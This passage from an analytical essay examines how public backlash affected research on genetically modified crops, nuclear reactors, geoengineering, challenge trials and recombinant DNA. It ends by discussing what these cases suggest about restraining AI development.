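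Developers abandoned trials that remained legal because a trial is a costly step towards a product, and there was little point in paying for one when no product could get approval. Opponents also destroyed trial plots. Syngenta, a Swiss seed and pesticide company, gave up testing fungus-resistant wheat in Germany after repeated attacks, according to the trade site SeedQuest. EU rules make the locations of trials public, and fields, like data centres, are hard to conceal.

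CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reported at the time that the researchers who documented the decline expected trials to surge once the new rules were in place. By 2007 notifications had doubled from their low point to 111, but this was still only 42% of the 1997 peak, even though the EU had grown from 15 countries to 27. The new members accounted for 31 of the 111.

As trials returned, their applicants, crops and locations also changed. Large companies submitted about 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007, while the share from universities and public institutes fell from around half to 15%. Maize rose from 26% of notifications in 1991–2001 to 57% in 2001–07. Spain became the main host. Italy had received 272 notifications by early 2002 but received only 6 under the new rules up to 2007, and Britain received 209 and 6 over the same periods.

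So the moratorium changed field research as well as delaying it. The trials that resumed were mostly run by companies, on one major crop, in countries that would accept them. Public institutes had tested a much wider range of plants, including fruit, trees and vegetables. The Commission's review suggests several reasons why they pulled back, among them the cost of permits and monitoring, vandalism, and a loss of scientific interest as the technique became routine. The last reason has little to do with opposition, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

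### Cancelled projects and laboratory work

The Joint Research Centre surveyed European companies, universities and research institutes between February and April 2002. Times Higher Education reported that 39% of respondents had cancelled at least one project on genetically modified organisms in the previous four years. The share was 61% in the private sector, which implies that it was below 39% among universities and public institutes. About two-thirds of large agricultural companies had cancelled a project, according to a *Nature Biotechnology* article copied by GMWatch.

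Respondents mostly blamed the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. But companies routinely cancel research projects, and the survey had no comparable figure for the years before the moratorium or for American firms. Companies that wanted looser rules also had an incentive to blame the rules. A laboratory that dropped one small project out of twenty counted the same as one that closed. The gap between companies and public institutes is more informative than the totals, because it suggests that research was most at risk where future sales were meant to fund it.

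European research on plants that make medicines, often tobacco, mostly stayed in the laboratory. About 11% of European laboratory projects involved such plants, but developers notified only 16 field trials of them between 1991 and 2001. US authorities issued 198 permits for such plants between 1991 and mid-2002.

Public money kept many laboratories running. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* describes 50 projects that the EU co-funded between 2001 and 2010. They concentrated on public concerns, such as food safety and environmental effects. The backlash therefore prompted some research, though studying the risks of modified crops is different from developing new ones.

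Basic plant science also seems to have suffered somewhat. Lheureux and Menrad cite an analysis that found a decline in European scientific publications on plant biotechnology, which they connect to uncertainty over commercial approval. The timing fits, but there may have been other causes. Times Higher Education's *Last biotech moves GM research to US* reports that one professor, Trewavas, had seen fewer students choose molecular courses because they no longer expected a career in the field. Mike Gale of the John Innes Centre, a British plant research institute, accepted that applied work in Britain had become difficult but said that fundamental research was still strong.

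### Companies that moved their research

Syngenta moved its British research on modified crops to North Carolina in 2004, cutting about 130 jobs at its Jealott's Hill centre. About two-thirds of its biotechnology research was already in North Carolina, according to Chemistry World's *Syngenta plans to transfer GM research to the US*. A spokesman said the company needed to do development work in the countries where it would sell the crops. Syngenta kept Jealott's Hill open for other research and planned to spend £10 million on a new biology building there.

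The best-documented case is BASF, which in 2012 moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology subsidiary from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It also stopped work on four kinds of potato for the European market, a further blight-resistant starch potato and a fungus-resistant wheat. The company said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology, and that developing products only for European fields made no business sense.

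Only some of the research left Europe, although press reports described this as research leaving the continent. In its announcement, reproduced in GMWatch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), BASF planned to cut 78 positions and transfer another 123 from two German sites, leaving 140 fewer positions in Europe. If 78 of those 140 were cuts, about 62 of the transferred positions left Europe and the other 61 stayed. The company said it would strengthen its laboratories in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium, because of the universities there. It kept the laboratories that discovered useful genes but moved or stopped much of the work of turning those genes into crops.

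A month later, as part of its expansion in the United States, BASF (2012) announced a $33 million investment in offices, laboratories and greenhouses in North Carolina, partly for research on insecticides. In January 2013 it stopped seeking European approval for three of the potatoes, citing regulatory uncertainty and "threats of field destructions" (BASF, 2013). In the same announcement, it extended its work on fungal resistance from soybeans to maize, using knowledge developed in Limburgerhof, Germany, in crops for American farmers.

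Some cuts had causes other than European opposition. The 2013 announcement also ended a project on more nutritious maize in the United States and closed six field sites there. Three years later BASF (2016) reduced its plant biotechnology research in both North America and Europe to concentrate on the most promising projects. Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2012 that the industry had oversold the crops and ought to be smaller. If he was right, some European research would have closed even without public opposition, though that would not explain why companies moved the work they kept.

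### Planting and research abroad

The world area planted with genetically modified crops more than tripled between 2002 and 2019, to about 190 million hectares. The table gives approximate areas for 2019.

| Country | Modified crops, million hectares |
|---|---|
| United States | 71.5 |
| Brazil | 52.8 |
| Argentina | 24.0 |
| Canada | 12.5 |
| India | 11.9 |
| China | 3.2 |
| Spain | 0.1 |

American companies already led the field, so the industry could continue without Europe. Most of the land planted with genetically modified crops grows soya, maize, cotton or oilseed rape with the two traits that companies first sold in the 1990s, weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance. Programmes outside Europe spread the technology widely, but for a long time they offered farmers relatively little that was new. One exception was drought-tolerant maize, which BASF developed with Monsanto and US regulators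 approved in 2011.

China is the clearest case of a government that funded research on modified food and feed crops but kept them off the market. Lheureux and Menrad report that by the early 2000s it had the largest plant biotechnology research capacity outside the United States. Insect-resistant cotton already covered 51% of the country's cotton area in 2002. In 2008 the government began a 12-year programme to develop modified crops, with a budget of roughly 24 billion yuan (about $3.5 billion). The following year it gave safety certificates to two types of insect-resistant rice and a maize for animal feed. Public distrust of modified food was strong, and officials did not grant the further permits companies needed to sell the seed.

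That delay lasted more than a decade. China issued safety certificates for new types of maize and soya around the start of 2020, held trial plantings, and at the end of 2023 approved 37 maize and 14 soya varieties for sale, but not the rice. In 2017 ChemChina, a Chinese state company, bought Syngenta for $43 billion, gaining control of research that Syngenta had earlier moved from Britain to North Carolina. Chinese research survived because the state was willing to pay for it for years without sales, which few private companies could have done.

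In October 2009 India's regulators cleared a genetically modified aubergine, developed by the Indian seed company Mahyco, that produces its own insecticide. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public hearings in seven cities and in February 2010 imposed a moratorium, citing public opposition and a lack of scientific agreement. The moratorium covered only the aubergine, and Indian farmers continued to grow modified cotton on millions of hectares. Neighbouring Bangladesh approved aubergines with the same modification in 2013 and its farmers planted them the following year, so research that the moratorium had kept off the Indian market was used abroad.

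Public research in India also continued. Scientists at the University of Delhi developed a modified mustard that the government cleared for environmental release in 2022, though court challenges then delayed it. In 2025 the government announced two types of gene-edited rice from public institutes, after exempting some forms of gene editing from its rules on modified crops.

### The EU's rules on gene editing

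Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point and need not add anything from another species. The EU's 2001 law restricting modified organisms came out of the backlash of the 1990s, before gene editing existed in its current form. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law covered gene editing too.

The EU has now changed its rules for some of these plants. The Commission proposed the new rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and the national governments finished adopting them on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules. The Commission also has to write the detailed procedures for verifying and authorising plants, and it asked for evidence on those procedures in August and September 2026.

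The regulation covers plants with targeted changes to their own DNA and plants with added genes from species they could breed with. It divides them into two categories, as The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains:

- Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the rules treat them like ordinary plants, though seed bags must carry a label and a public database must list the varieties.
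- Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, approval and labelling, and national governments can still ban their cultivation.

Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't qualify for category 1, the easier route. These two traits dominate planting abroad, so Europe has kept its barriers against the crops that provoked the original opposition. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. The easier route still faces opposition from Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a consumer group, which complains that shoppers will have no label to identify food from category 1 plants, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026).

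Laboratory science in Europe survived the backlash, with some damage that is hard to measure. Outdoor trials shrank most, especially those run by public institutes and small firms. Large companies moved much of their product development to countries where they could sell seed. Reactor programmes also lost the stage between laboratory research and deployment when governments abandoned demonstration plants. Crop research moved so readily partly because a seed company can test its crops in another country far more cheaply than a government can rebuild a reactor programme there.

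## Statistical studies of what accidents and halted building did to cost and invention

The number of working reactors in the world climbed steeply until 1985 and has grown much more slowly since the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) try to measure this change in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft that covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They compare the yearly change in each country's number of working reactors before and after the accident.

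| Reactors added per country per year | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole period | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Change after Chernobyl, simplest comparison | −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| Change, allowing for income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Change, allowing for each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

Allowing for trends, the average democracy added about one fewer reactor a year after Chernobyl. But the calculation only compares the periods before and after 1986. News of the accident reached every country, so there is no unaffected country to use as a comparison. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, and the calculation would attribute any effect of cheap oil to the accident. The estimates also depend heavily on the adjustments. The simplest comparison shows no change outside the democracies.

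Counting working reactors is also a problem because a reactor that opened in 1987 reflects a decision from the 1970s. American utilities were still building plants they had ordered before 1974. Once those were finished, openings would have stopped with or without Chernobyl. An accident can reduce the count quickly only by closing old plants or delaying unfinished ones. An earlier abstract, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), attributes the drop to longer construction delays in democracies.

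The contrast between democracies and other countries is more informative than the before-and-after comparison, but democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, so they had more growth to lose. Some, notably France, were also running out of demand for more nuclear power.

Makarin and colleagues have better evidence on how Chernobyl affected politics. They examined 37,203 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014, comparing each member's votes over time. Before the accident, members tended to cast fewer anti-nuclear votes when they received more donations from fossil fuel companies. Afterwards, they tended to cast more. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident. Companies may give money to politicians they expect to agree with them, so the donations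 may not have changed any votes. Still, the pattern suggests that rival industries made use of public fear, and that people who were never afraid of a technology can strengthen a backlash against it.

### Accidents and construction starts

Construction starts respond to an accident sooner than reactor openings do. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2013) studies how much reactor capacity 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. She relates this to the previous year's construction starts and energy use, and to three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and a partial meltdown at Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969.

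She estimates that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide and that Three Mile Island did not, though it had a large negative effect within the United States that lasted to the end of the data. The journal version, *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (2014), reaches the same conclusion about the worldwide effects.

Her estimate for Chernobyl is −0.82 on a logarithmic scale, which she reads as 82% more new capacity had the accident not happened. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the figure means something larger:

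e^−0.82 = 0.44

Construction starts would then have been 56% lower than without the accident. Adding a worldwide time trend shrinks the estimate to −0.54, or 42% lower. Neither percentage deserves much weight. No reactor was started in at least half of the country-years, and because zero has no logarithm, Csereklyei had to add one megawatt to every figure. The estimates therefore combine the effect on whether a country built anything with the effect on how much it built.

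Csereklyei also let each accident affect each country for any number of years, ran all 30,504 combinations per country, and kept the one that fitted best. Some of the best-fitting combinations make no sense, as she acknowledges. A minor Swiss accident appears to have held back Chinese construction until 2004, and Chernobyl appears to have boosted Japanese construction until 1993. Choosing the durations that fit best and then testing them on the same data also makes a chance result look more certain than it is.

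If the durations are reliable, they suggest that Chernobyl delayed building in some countries. Its effect ended in 1995 in China and 1999 in India. It supposedly lasted until 2005 in South Korea, but the country kept building throughout, which makes that date doubtful. In many other countries the effect was still present when the data ended, so it could have been a long delay or a ceiling on building.

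Researchers disagree about how Three Mile Island affected reactor construction. According to Csereklyei's summary, a 2012 study by Matthew Fuhrmann found that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both seriously reduced it. The study also found that countries with existing nuclear programmes were likely to keep building, while newcomers became much less likely to start. All these studies have thousands of observations but only two or three accidents, and adding more countries or years doesn't add more major accidents.

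A halt in one country can also affect construction in others. If an American halt left a supplier with spare capacity to sell abroad, foreign construction would rise, and a comparison between the two countries would exaggerate the damage. If the halt frightened foreign lenders, foreign construction would fall, and the comparison would understate the damage. Fukushima added a third major accident, but national responses to it varied widely. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes these responses and tries to separate the accident's effect on policy from other influences.

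### Patents on reactor technology

If stalled building slowed research, inventors should have patented less. *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?* (Berthélemy, 2012) counted 7,999 reactor inventions with patent applications in 12 wealthy countries between 1974 and 2008. The yearly number fell from 371 in 1984 to 82 in 2005. Public spending on reactor research in those countries fell over about the same period, from nearly $2 billion in 1985 to $300 million in 2003.

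Two lines can fall together for many reasons, so Berthélemy compared changes within each country after removing whatever affected all 12 in the same year. Because inventors work ahead of the market, he matched each year's patents with the construction that began four years later. The table gives his main estimates as the effect of doubling each quantity. The last column gives more weight to patents that later inventors cited, a rough sign of their value.

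| Quantity doubled | Change in patents | Change weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on reactor research | +5% | +9% |
| Building at home | +4% | +6% |
| Building in the rest of the world | +9% | +10% |
| Capacity cancelled during construction | −4% | −3% |

These effects are small, but a halt is a much bigger change than a halving. The average country in the data started 381 megawatts a year. Cutting that to zero would lower patents by about 30% under Berthélemy's formula, though this figure is very rough because of how the formula treats zeros. Patents actually fell by 78% between 1984 and 2005, so the loss of domestic building could explain only part of the drop.

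The estimate for foreign building matters most for the claim that research survives a backlash. About 61% of the inventions also had patent applications in at least one other country, so a firm whose home market had closed still had a reason to invent. American and German suppliers could keep improving reactors for Asian customers, much as European seed companies worked for American farmers. But this estimate is also one of the less secure ones, because all 12 countries face nearly the same "rest of the world" in any given year, and little variation is left once Berthélemy removes what they have in common.

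Berthélemy interprets cancellations as political decisions that followed the accidents. Of the 51 abandoned projects in his data, 41 were American, and American utilities had strong commercial reasons to cancel. A fall in electricity demand would have discouraged inventors too. Causation could also run backwards in the estimates for building, since a good new design may persuade a utility to build four years later.

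A temporary halt could do lasting harm because inventors build on earlier inventions. He estimates that a country with a 10% smaller stock of past patents produces about 4% fewer new ones. The stock loses 10% of its value each year unless new work replaces it. A country that patents less for a decade would therefore restart with a smaller stock, and growth could take years to return to its old rate even if orders came back at once.

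Patents are a poor measure of invention, however. Firms keep some inventions secret, and governments have sometimes classified nuclear ones. Berthélemy left out Russia and China because he thought patents meant something different there. He also left out breeder reactors because they had not reached the market. His data therefore exclude much of the foreign work and most of the large demonstration projects.

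Even a simple count of patents depends on how the search is done. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, describes a 2023 search of the 600 latest patent publications with "nuclear reactor" in the title or abstract. Inventors had first filed 98.7% of them in China. China also led in a broader search, but by a smaller margin.

The evidence for the years since Fukushima consists mostly of patent counts. The US patent office granted 120 nuclear patents in 2011, 256 in 2014 and 224 in 2016, according to the National Science Board's *USPTO patents granted in nuclear energy technology, by region, country, or economy* (2018). These counts show no collapse, but patents often take years to be granted, so some of these inventions predate the accident. Growth in patents also doesn't mean that the inventions have buyers. *Invention, Innovation, and Diffusion of Nuclear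 Reactor Technologies*, a conference abstract, reports that American companies developing new kinds of reactor struggle to finance them and that markets for them are hard to identify.

### The range of modified crops

A backlash may also change what researchers work on without reducing the total amount of work. In 2009 Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett published a study of genetically modified crops with qualities meant to appeal to shoppers or food companies, such as better nutrition or slower ripening. According to UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, they traced the history of 558 such innovations and surveyed another 49 that developers expected by 2015. The flow of new innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined.

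Zilberman linked the decline to Europe's halt in approvals that year and its effect on regulators elsewhere. Crops with farming traits, such as insect resistance, had moved quickly to market, which supports his explanation a little because it rules out a general failure of the technology. But developers had brought those traits to market before the halt, and Lheureux and Menrad thought crops with altered nutrients were harder to develop and sell, even in the United States. The timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group, paid for part of the study.

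By contrast, Kalaitzandonakes, Magnier and Kolympiris found that research spending by seed and agricultural biotechnology firms and the number of patents held by the largest firms both grew exponentially over three decades. They looked for signs that firms were accumulating patents merely to obstruct competitors and found none, so they concluded that invention was probably speeding up.

Both findings can be true. Firms could spend more each year on maize and soya for the countries that accepted them, while giving up on tomatoes or wheat that depended on European sales. Anyone looking only at total spending would have seen a healthy industry and missed the products that never appeared.

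### Learning by building

Stalled deployment can slow a technology even when laboratories keep all their money, because engineers, suppliers and construction crews learn from building it. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units built so far, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

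Suppose a reactor costs 100 when an industry has built 10 of them. At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls to 80 by the 20th reactor, 64 by the 40th and 51 by the 80th:

100 × 0.8³ = 51.2

If building stops at 10, cost stays at 100. It may even rise if experienced crews retire and suppliers close, which the formula ignores.

The effect on cost over time depends on how fast building grows after a halt. If cumulative output had been doubling every five years, cost would have been falling by about 4.4% a year. A five-year halt followed by growth at the old rate would delay each later cost reduction by five years. If cumulative output doubled only every ten years after the halt, the slope would change, and cost would fall by just 2.2% a year.

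Foreign programmes can make up for the lost learning only if experience transfers between countries. Manufacturers can export a better pump or fuel rod, or its design, but a construction crew's skill mostly stays where the crew works. An American utility may therefore gain little from the 70 reactors built abroad.

### The dispute over reactor costs

The example assumes that building made reactors cheaper. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. They found that costs had risen steeply in the United States, risen far less in several other countries, and fallen in South Korea. They concluded that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes it more expensive over time. Makarin and colleagues cite the study as finding that licensing, regulatory delays and required changes to existing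 designs contributed to rising costs.

Peter Lang fitted learning curves to these figures in 2017. He found that costs fell as builders gained experience until about 1970, then began to rise with each further doubling of experience. He calculated that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth as much if the early learning had continued. To get that figure, he projected a young industry's learning rate over more than four decades. Many technologies get cheaper quickly at first and then more slowly, so his figure probably overstates what the world lost.

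Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler criticised the 2016 study for using data selectively and for including early experimental and demonstration reactors, which they said distort the trend. The objection about early reactors also weakens Lang's result. Small experimental plants cost a great deal per unit of power, so the move to full-sized commercial plants would look like rapid learning even if builders had learned little.

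They also objected to the use of overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in a single night and pay no interest. The measure is useful for comparing designs, but it leaves out much of the cost of delay. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over the construction period and borrows at 10%, interest adds about 36% to the bill over seven years and 78% over twelve. American building times rose from roughly seven years to twelve during the 1970s. If opponents made reactors more expensive mainly by slowing construction, overnight costs would exclude much of their effect.

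If Lang is right that costs had already turned upward by 1970, neither Three Mile Island nor Chernobyl could have started the rise. The reactors that utilities failed to build in the 1980s also would not necessarily have made later ones cheaper. With a learning rate of minus 20%, three more doublings would have raised the cost by 73%.

Organised opposition remains a possible cause, since it began before 1970. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) tests this by comparing the construction costs of nuclear and coal plants across American states. States whose politics were more favourable to environmental causes had higher costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Higher wages or interest rates would have affected both kinds of plant. Opponents had less reason to obstruct coal plants, because many leading environmentalists then preferred coal to nuclear power.

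The paper treats this only as suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs. States with strong environmental movements may also have differed in ways that affected only reactors, such as California's earthquake risk. But if opposition did raise costs, utilities that cancelled reactors because they had become too expensive were partly responding to the backlash, even when no protester or politician had told them to stop.

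## Comparisons across technologies, including cases where research stopped too

Some research on nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops continued after the public turned against them. But opponents of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, stopped outdoor experiments before anyone had deployed it. To find out which outcome is more common, researchers would need to compare many technologies that met opposition, including those where the opposition failed.

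### How the comparative studies chose their cases

AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related work, then picked promising ones to study, according to *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. By 2023 Jeffrey Heninger had completed three case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists others that the project had not investigated, including airships, fracking and modified crops. Because every case was chosen for an appearance of restraint, the project can describe how restraint happens but not how often opposition succeeds.

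*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, includes delays from any cause. His examples range from nuclear-powered aircraft to English sawmills, which went unbuilt for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas has described a working list of about 160 candidates, many of which still needed analysis. He thinks the true number is higher, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and people later assume they would never have worked. But some probably would not have worked. Early electric cars, for instance, had poor batteries, though Maas attributes their decline to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine.

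For nuclear weapons, his survey does give something close to a success rate. Governments started or considered roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but often for diplomatic or financial reasons, so this is weak evidence about public backlash.

In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology*, Martin Bauer (1995), a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, compares nuclear power, computing and biotechnology. He chose them for their importance rather than for how they turned out, and governments and forecasters treated all three as leading technologies after 1945. He judges that resistance was strongest to nuclear power and weakest to computing. His comparison is more useful than a list of technologies that people resisted successfully, because he can ask what was different about computing.

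Part of Bauer's answer is that nuclear power needed the most capital and stood on a few large sites, often under state control, so voters could accept or reject it as a whole. People accept or refuse computers in many small choices at home and at work, which makes a mass movement against them less likely. With only three technologies, though, Bauer can't tell which difference mattered most. The 1995 collection also left out East Asia and Eastern Europe, and so many of the foreign programmes. Welsh called the collection "rather uneven" in a review, *Appeasing the Luddites*, but welcomed its comparison of nuclear power with biotechnology.

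Bauer's later book, *Atoms, bytes and genes* (2015), compares public resistance to technology with pain, which signals that something is wrong and makes a person move differently. If the comparison holds, a backlash will more often redirect a technology than stop it. Seed companies responded roughly this way when they concentrated on maize and soya for the countries that would accept them.

Lists of technologies that were restrained are also likely to miss backlashes that had some other effect. In the United States, opposition to in vitro fertilisation had almost the opposite effect to opposition to reactors. From the 1970s the federal government largely refused to pay for research on human embryos, while private clinics went on to treat large numbers of patients.

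### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would spread fine particles through the stratosphere. AI Impacts roughly estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone would gain far less, perhaps a net $10 billion a year.

For decades climate scientists treated the subject as taboo, and journals published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, published an essay calling for research. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Interest in climate change was also growing, but not nearly fast enough to explain a rise of at least 25-fold in about three years. The taboo had held back research that required little more than a computer and a journal that would publish it.

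Outdoor research did not grow in the same way. In 2023 AI Impacts counted two attempts since 2010 to test particles in the stratosphere, neither of which went ahead. The better known was SCoPEx, a Harvard project that planned to release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. Its first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected, as did environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight having taken place.

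Opponents worried more about what the experiment would lead to than about its two kilograms of dust, which could not have changed the climate. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports their fear that outdoor tests would gradually lead to billionaires or single countries using the technology without the public's agreement. It also describes an American experiment with sea-salt mist that a city council shut down.

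Opposition to geoengineering in the United States now comes from right-wing populist groups as well as environmentalists, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) reports that community opposition has stopped many experiments. Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, and other states have considered bills that would ban outdoor research too. Some of the bills treat geoengineering as the same thing as "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails.

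Governments have also been reluctant to fund research. AI Impacts attributes this to the opposition of most climate scientists, whose reports for the UN's climate panel do not recommend experiments. Governments won't deploy a technology without evidence that it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that could provide that evidence. Funding has since become less scarce. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, some of it for small outdoor experiments.

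There was no product, so lost sales can't explain any of this, and opponents attacked the research itself. Computer modelling still grew quickly once scientists were willing to publish it.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. Critics object to the research itself. In the United States, such a trial normally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that judges the ethics of studies on people. Congress established the boards in 1974, two years after the public learned that government doctors in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) traces the boards' authority to a 1978 government report on research ethics.

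AI Impacts thinks the boards are too cautious because the public will blame a board if a volunteer dies but won't credit it if a vaccine arrives early. The danger to volunteers has been small so far. Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science* describes a review of past challenge trials that found serious adverse events in 24 volunteers (0.2%) and no deaths.

Covid is the main example of the harm this caution might have caused. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought vaccine licences forward by one to eight months. *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?* (Quigley, 2024) notes that many bioethicists rejected such trials.

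*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) gives a more complicated explanation for why the challenge trials came late. Researchers proposed them in March 2020, but preparing a suitable strain of the virus took months. Meanwhile, the US government spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines. Large ordinary trials began in July and had results by November, partly because the virus was spreading so widely that many participants caught it. Johnson & Johnson and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) both arranged for laboratories to make a strain, but neither had one ready in time to matter. Britain ran the first Covid challenge trial in March 2021, when vaccines were already in use.

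Keener officials might have had a strain ready sooner, so ethical doubts probably contributed, but Rosenheck thinks efficient ordinary trials mattered more. She also describes challenge research as growing in the decade before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with Heninger's view that regulation had almost eliminated it. The objections restrained one method of research, while vaccine research as a whole went faster than ever.

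### Recombinant DNA

Geneticists paused some of their own work in 1974, before there was much public opposition to it. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July, a group led by biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off experiments that might create dangerous microbes. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The NIH issued formal rules in 1976 and later relaxed them. Bauer found that the Asilomar conference had little effect on the European public.

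In July 1976, local opposition led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to halt the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at the city's universities. The council allowed them about seven months later under a local law. Neither this halt nor the earlier one did the field obvious lasting harm. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978, and the insulin was on sale within a few years.

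The geneticists' pause delayed research by months and did not visibly change the rate of progress. They were few enough to reach an agreement, and they had little to lose by pausing because they had no products to sell. The case shows that researchers can stop and restart in an orderly way, but these geneticists were under much less pressure than they would have been after a serious accident.

### Whether stopping deployment also slows development

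In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa concludes from Heninger's three cases that limiting deployment also slowed development. He relies mainly on the learning curve. Because fewer reactors were built, costs stayed high, which discouraged further building. People also find a less developed technology harder to trust.

Of the three cases, only nuclear power clearly follows this sequence, and there Korzekwa relies on Peter Lang's disputed estimate that reactors were becoming cheaper until about 1970. In geoengineering, a lack of research held back deployment, not the other way around. Korzekwa expects that the scarcity of challenge trials has made researchers at least somewhat worse at running them, but he is unsure how much worse. Genetically modified crops, which he did not study, support his conclusion better because European field trials fell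 by almost four-fifths between 1997 and 2002 although they remained legal.

Korzekwa is "very uncertain" how far the finding applies to AI. Developers may be able to make dangerous systems with very little deployment, and it isn't clear where testing ends and deployment begins. A government might also allow only systems it considers safe, but by selling those, developers could still learn what they need to build dangerous ones. He also doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work, because AI is no longer a young field and many people have built careers in it.

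In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger makes the stronger claim that American regulation slowed reactor innovation worldwide, although the rules applied only in the United States. His evidence is that countries still build designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, is based on a 7-megawatt one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969.

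Heninger's explanation is that most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, which are hard to build up and don't simply move abroad when regulation crushes them. Copying an existing technology is much easier, because the designs and skills already exist. A ban in the leading country could therefore stop new inventions while doing little to stop other countries from using old ones. He gives Covid vaccines as another example. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines worked less well.

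The reactor evidence is weaker than it looks. Airliners still follow a layout from the 1950s, and nobody attributes that to a backlash. Utilities may have kept to water-cooled reactors because they already knew how to run them. China's gas-cooled reactor descends from a German one that shut in 1988, so German decisions also contributed to the gap. Still, no country took over the American role of quickly developing new types of reactor, although anyone confident in foreign programmes would have expected one to.

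A common reply is that AI developers will be harder to restrain because their private gains are much larger. Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who stood to gain. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, would have been cleaner air, which no company could charge for. He expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create. Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next.

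Large private gains don't always prevent regulation, however. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and still submit to ethics boards. Heninger also argues that policymakers can't easily distinguish AI's promised returns from the hype around other technologies. He wrote that in 2023, and AI companies' revenue has since given policymakers firmer evidence.

### When research survives a backlash

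The table compares kinds of research that the public or other scientists opposed. The entries are simplified, and several are matters of judgement.

| Research | Funding | Outside permission needed | Easy to see | Depended on sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval reactors | State | No | No | No | Continued |
| Breeder demonstration plants | State, at great cost | Yes | Yes | No | Ended in most countries |
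| Public crop laboratories | State, fairly cheap | Little | No | No | Continued, with some damage |
| Company crop laboratories | Private | Little | No | Yes | Many projects ended or moved |
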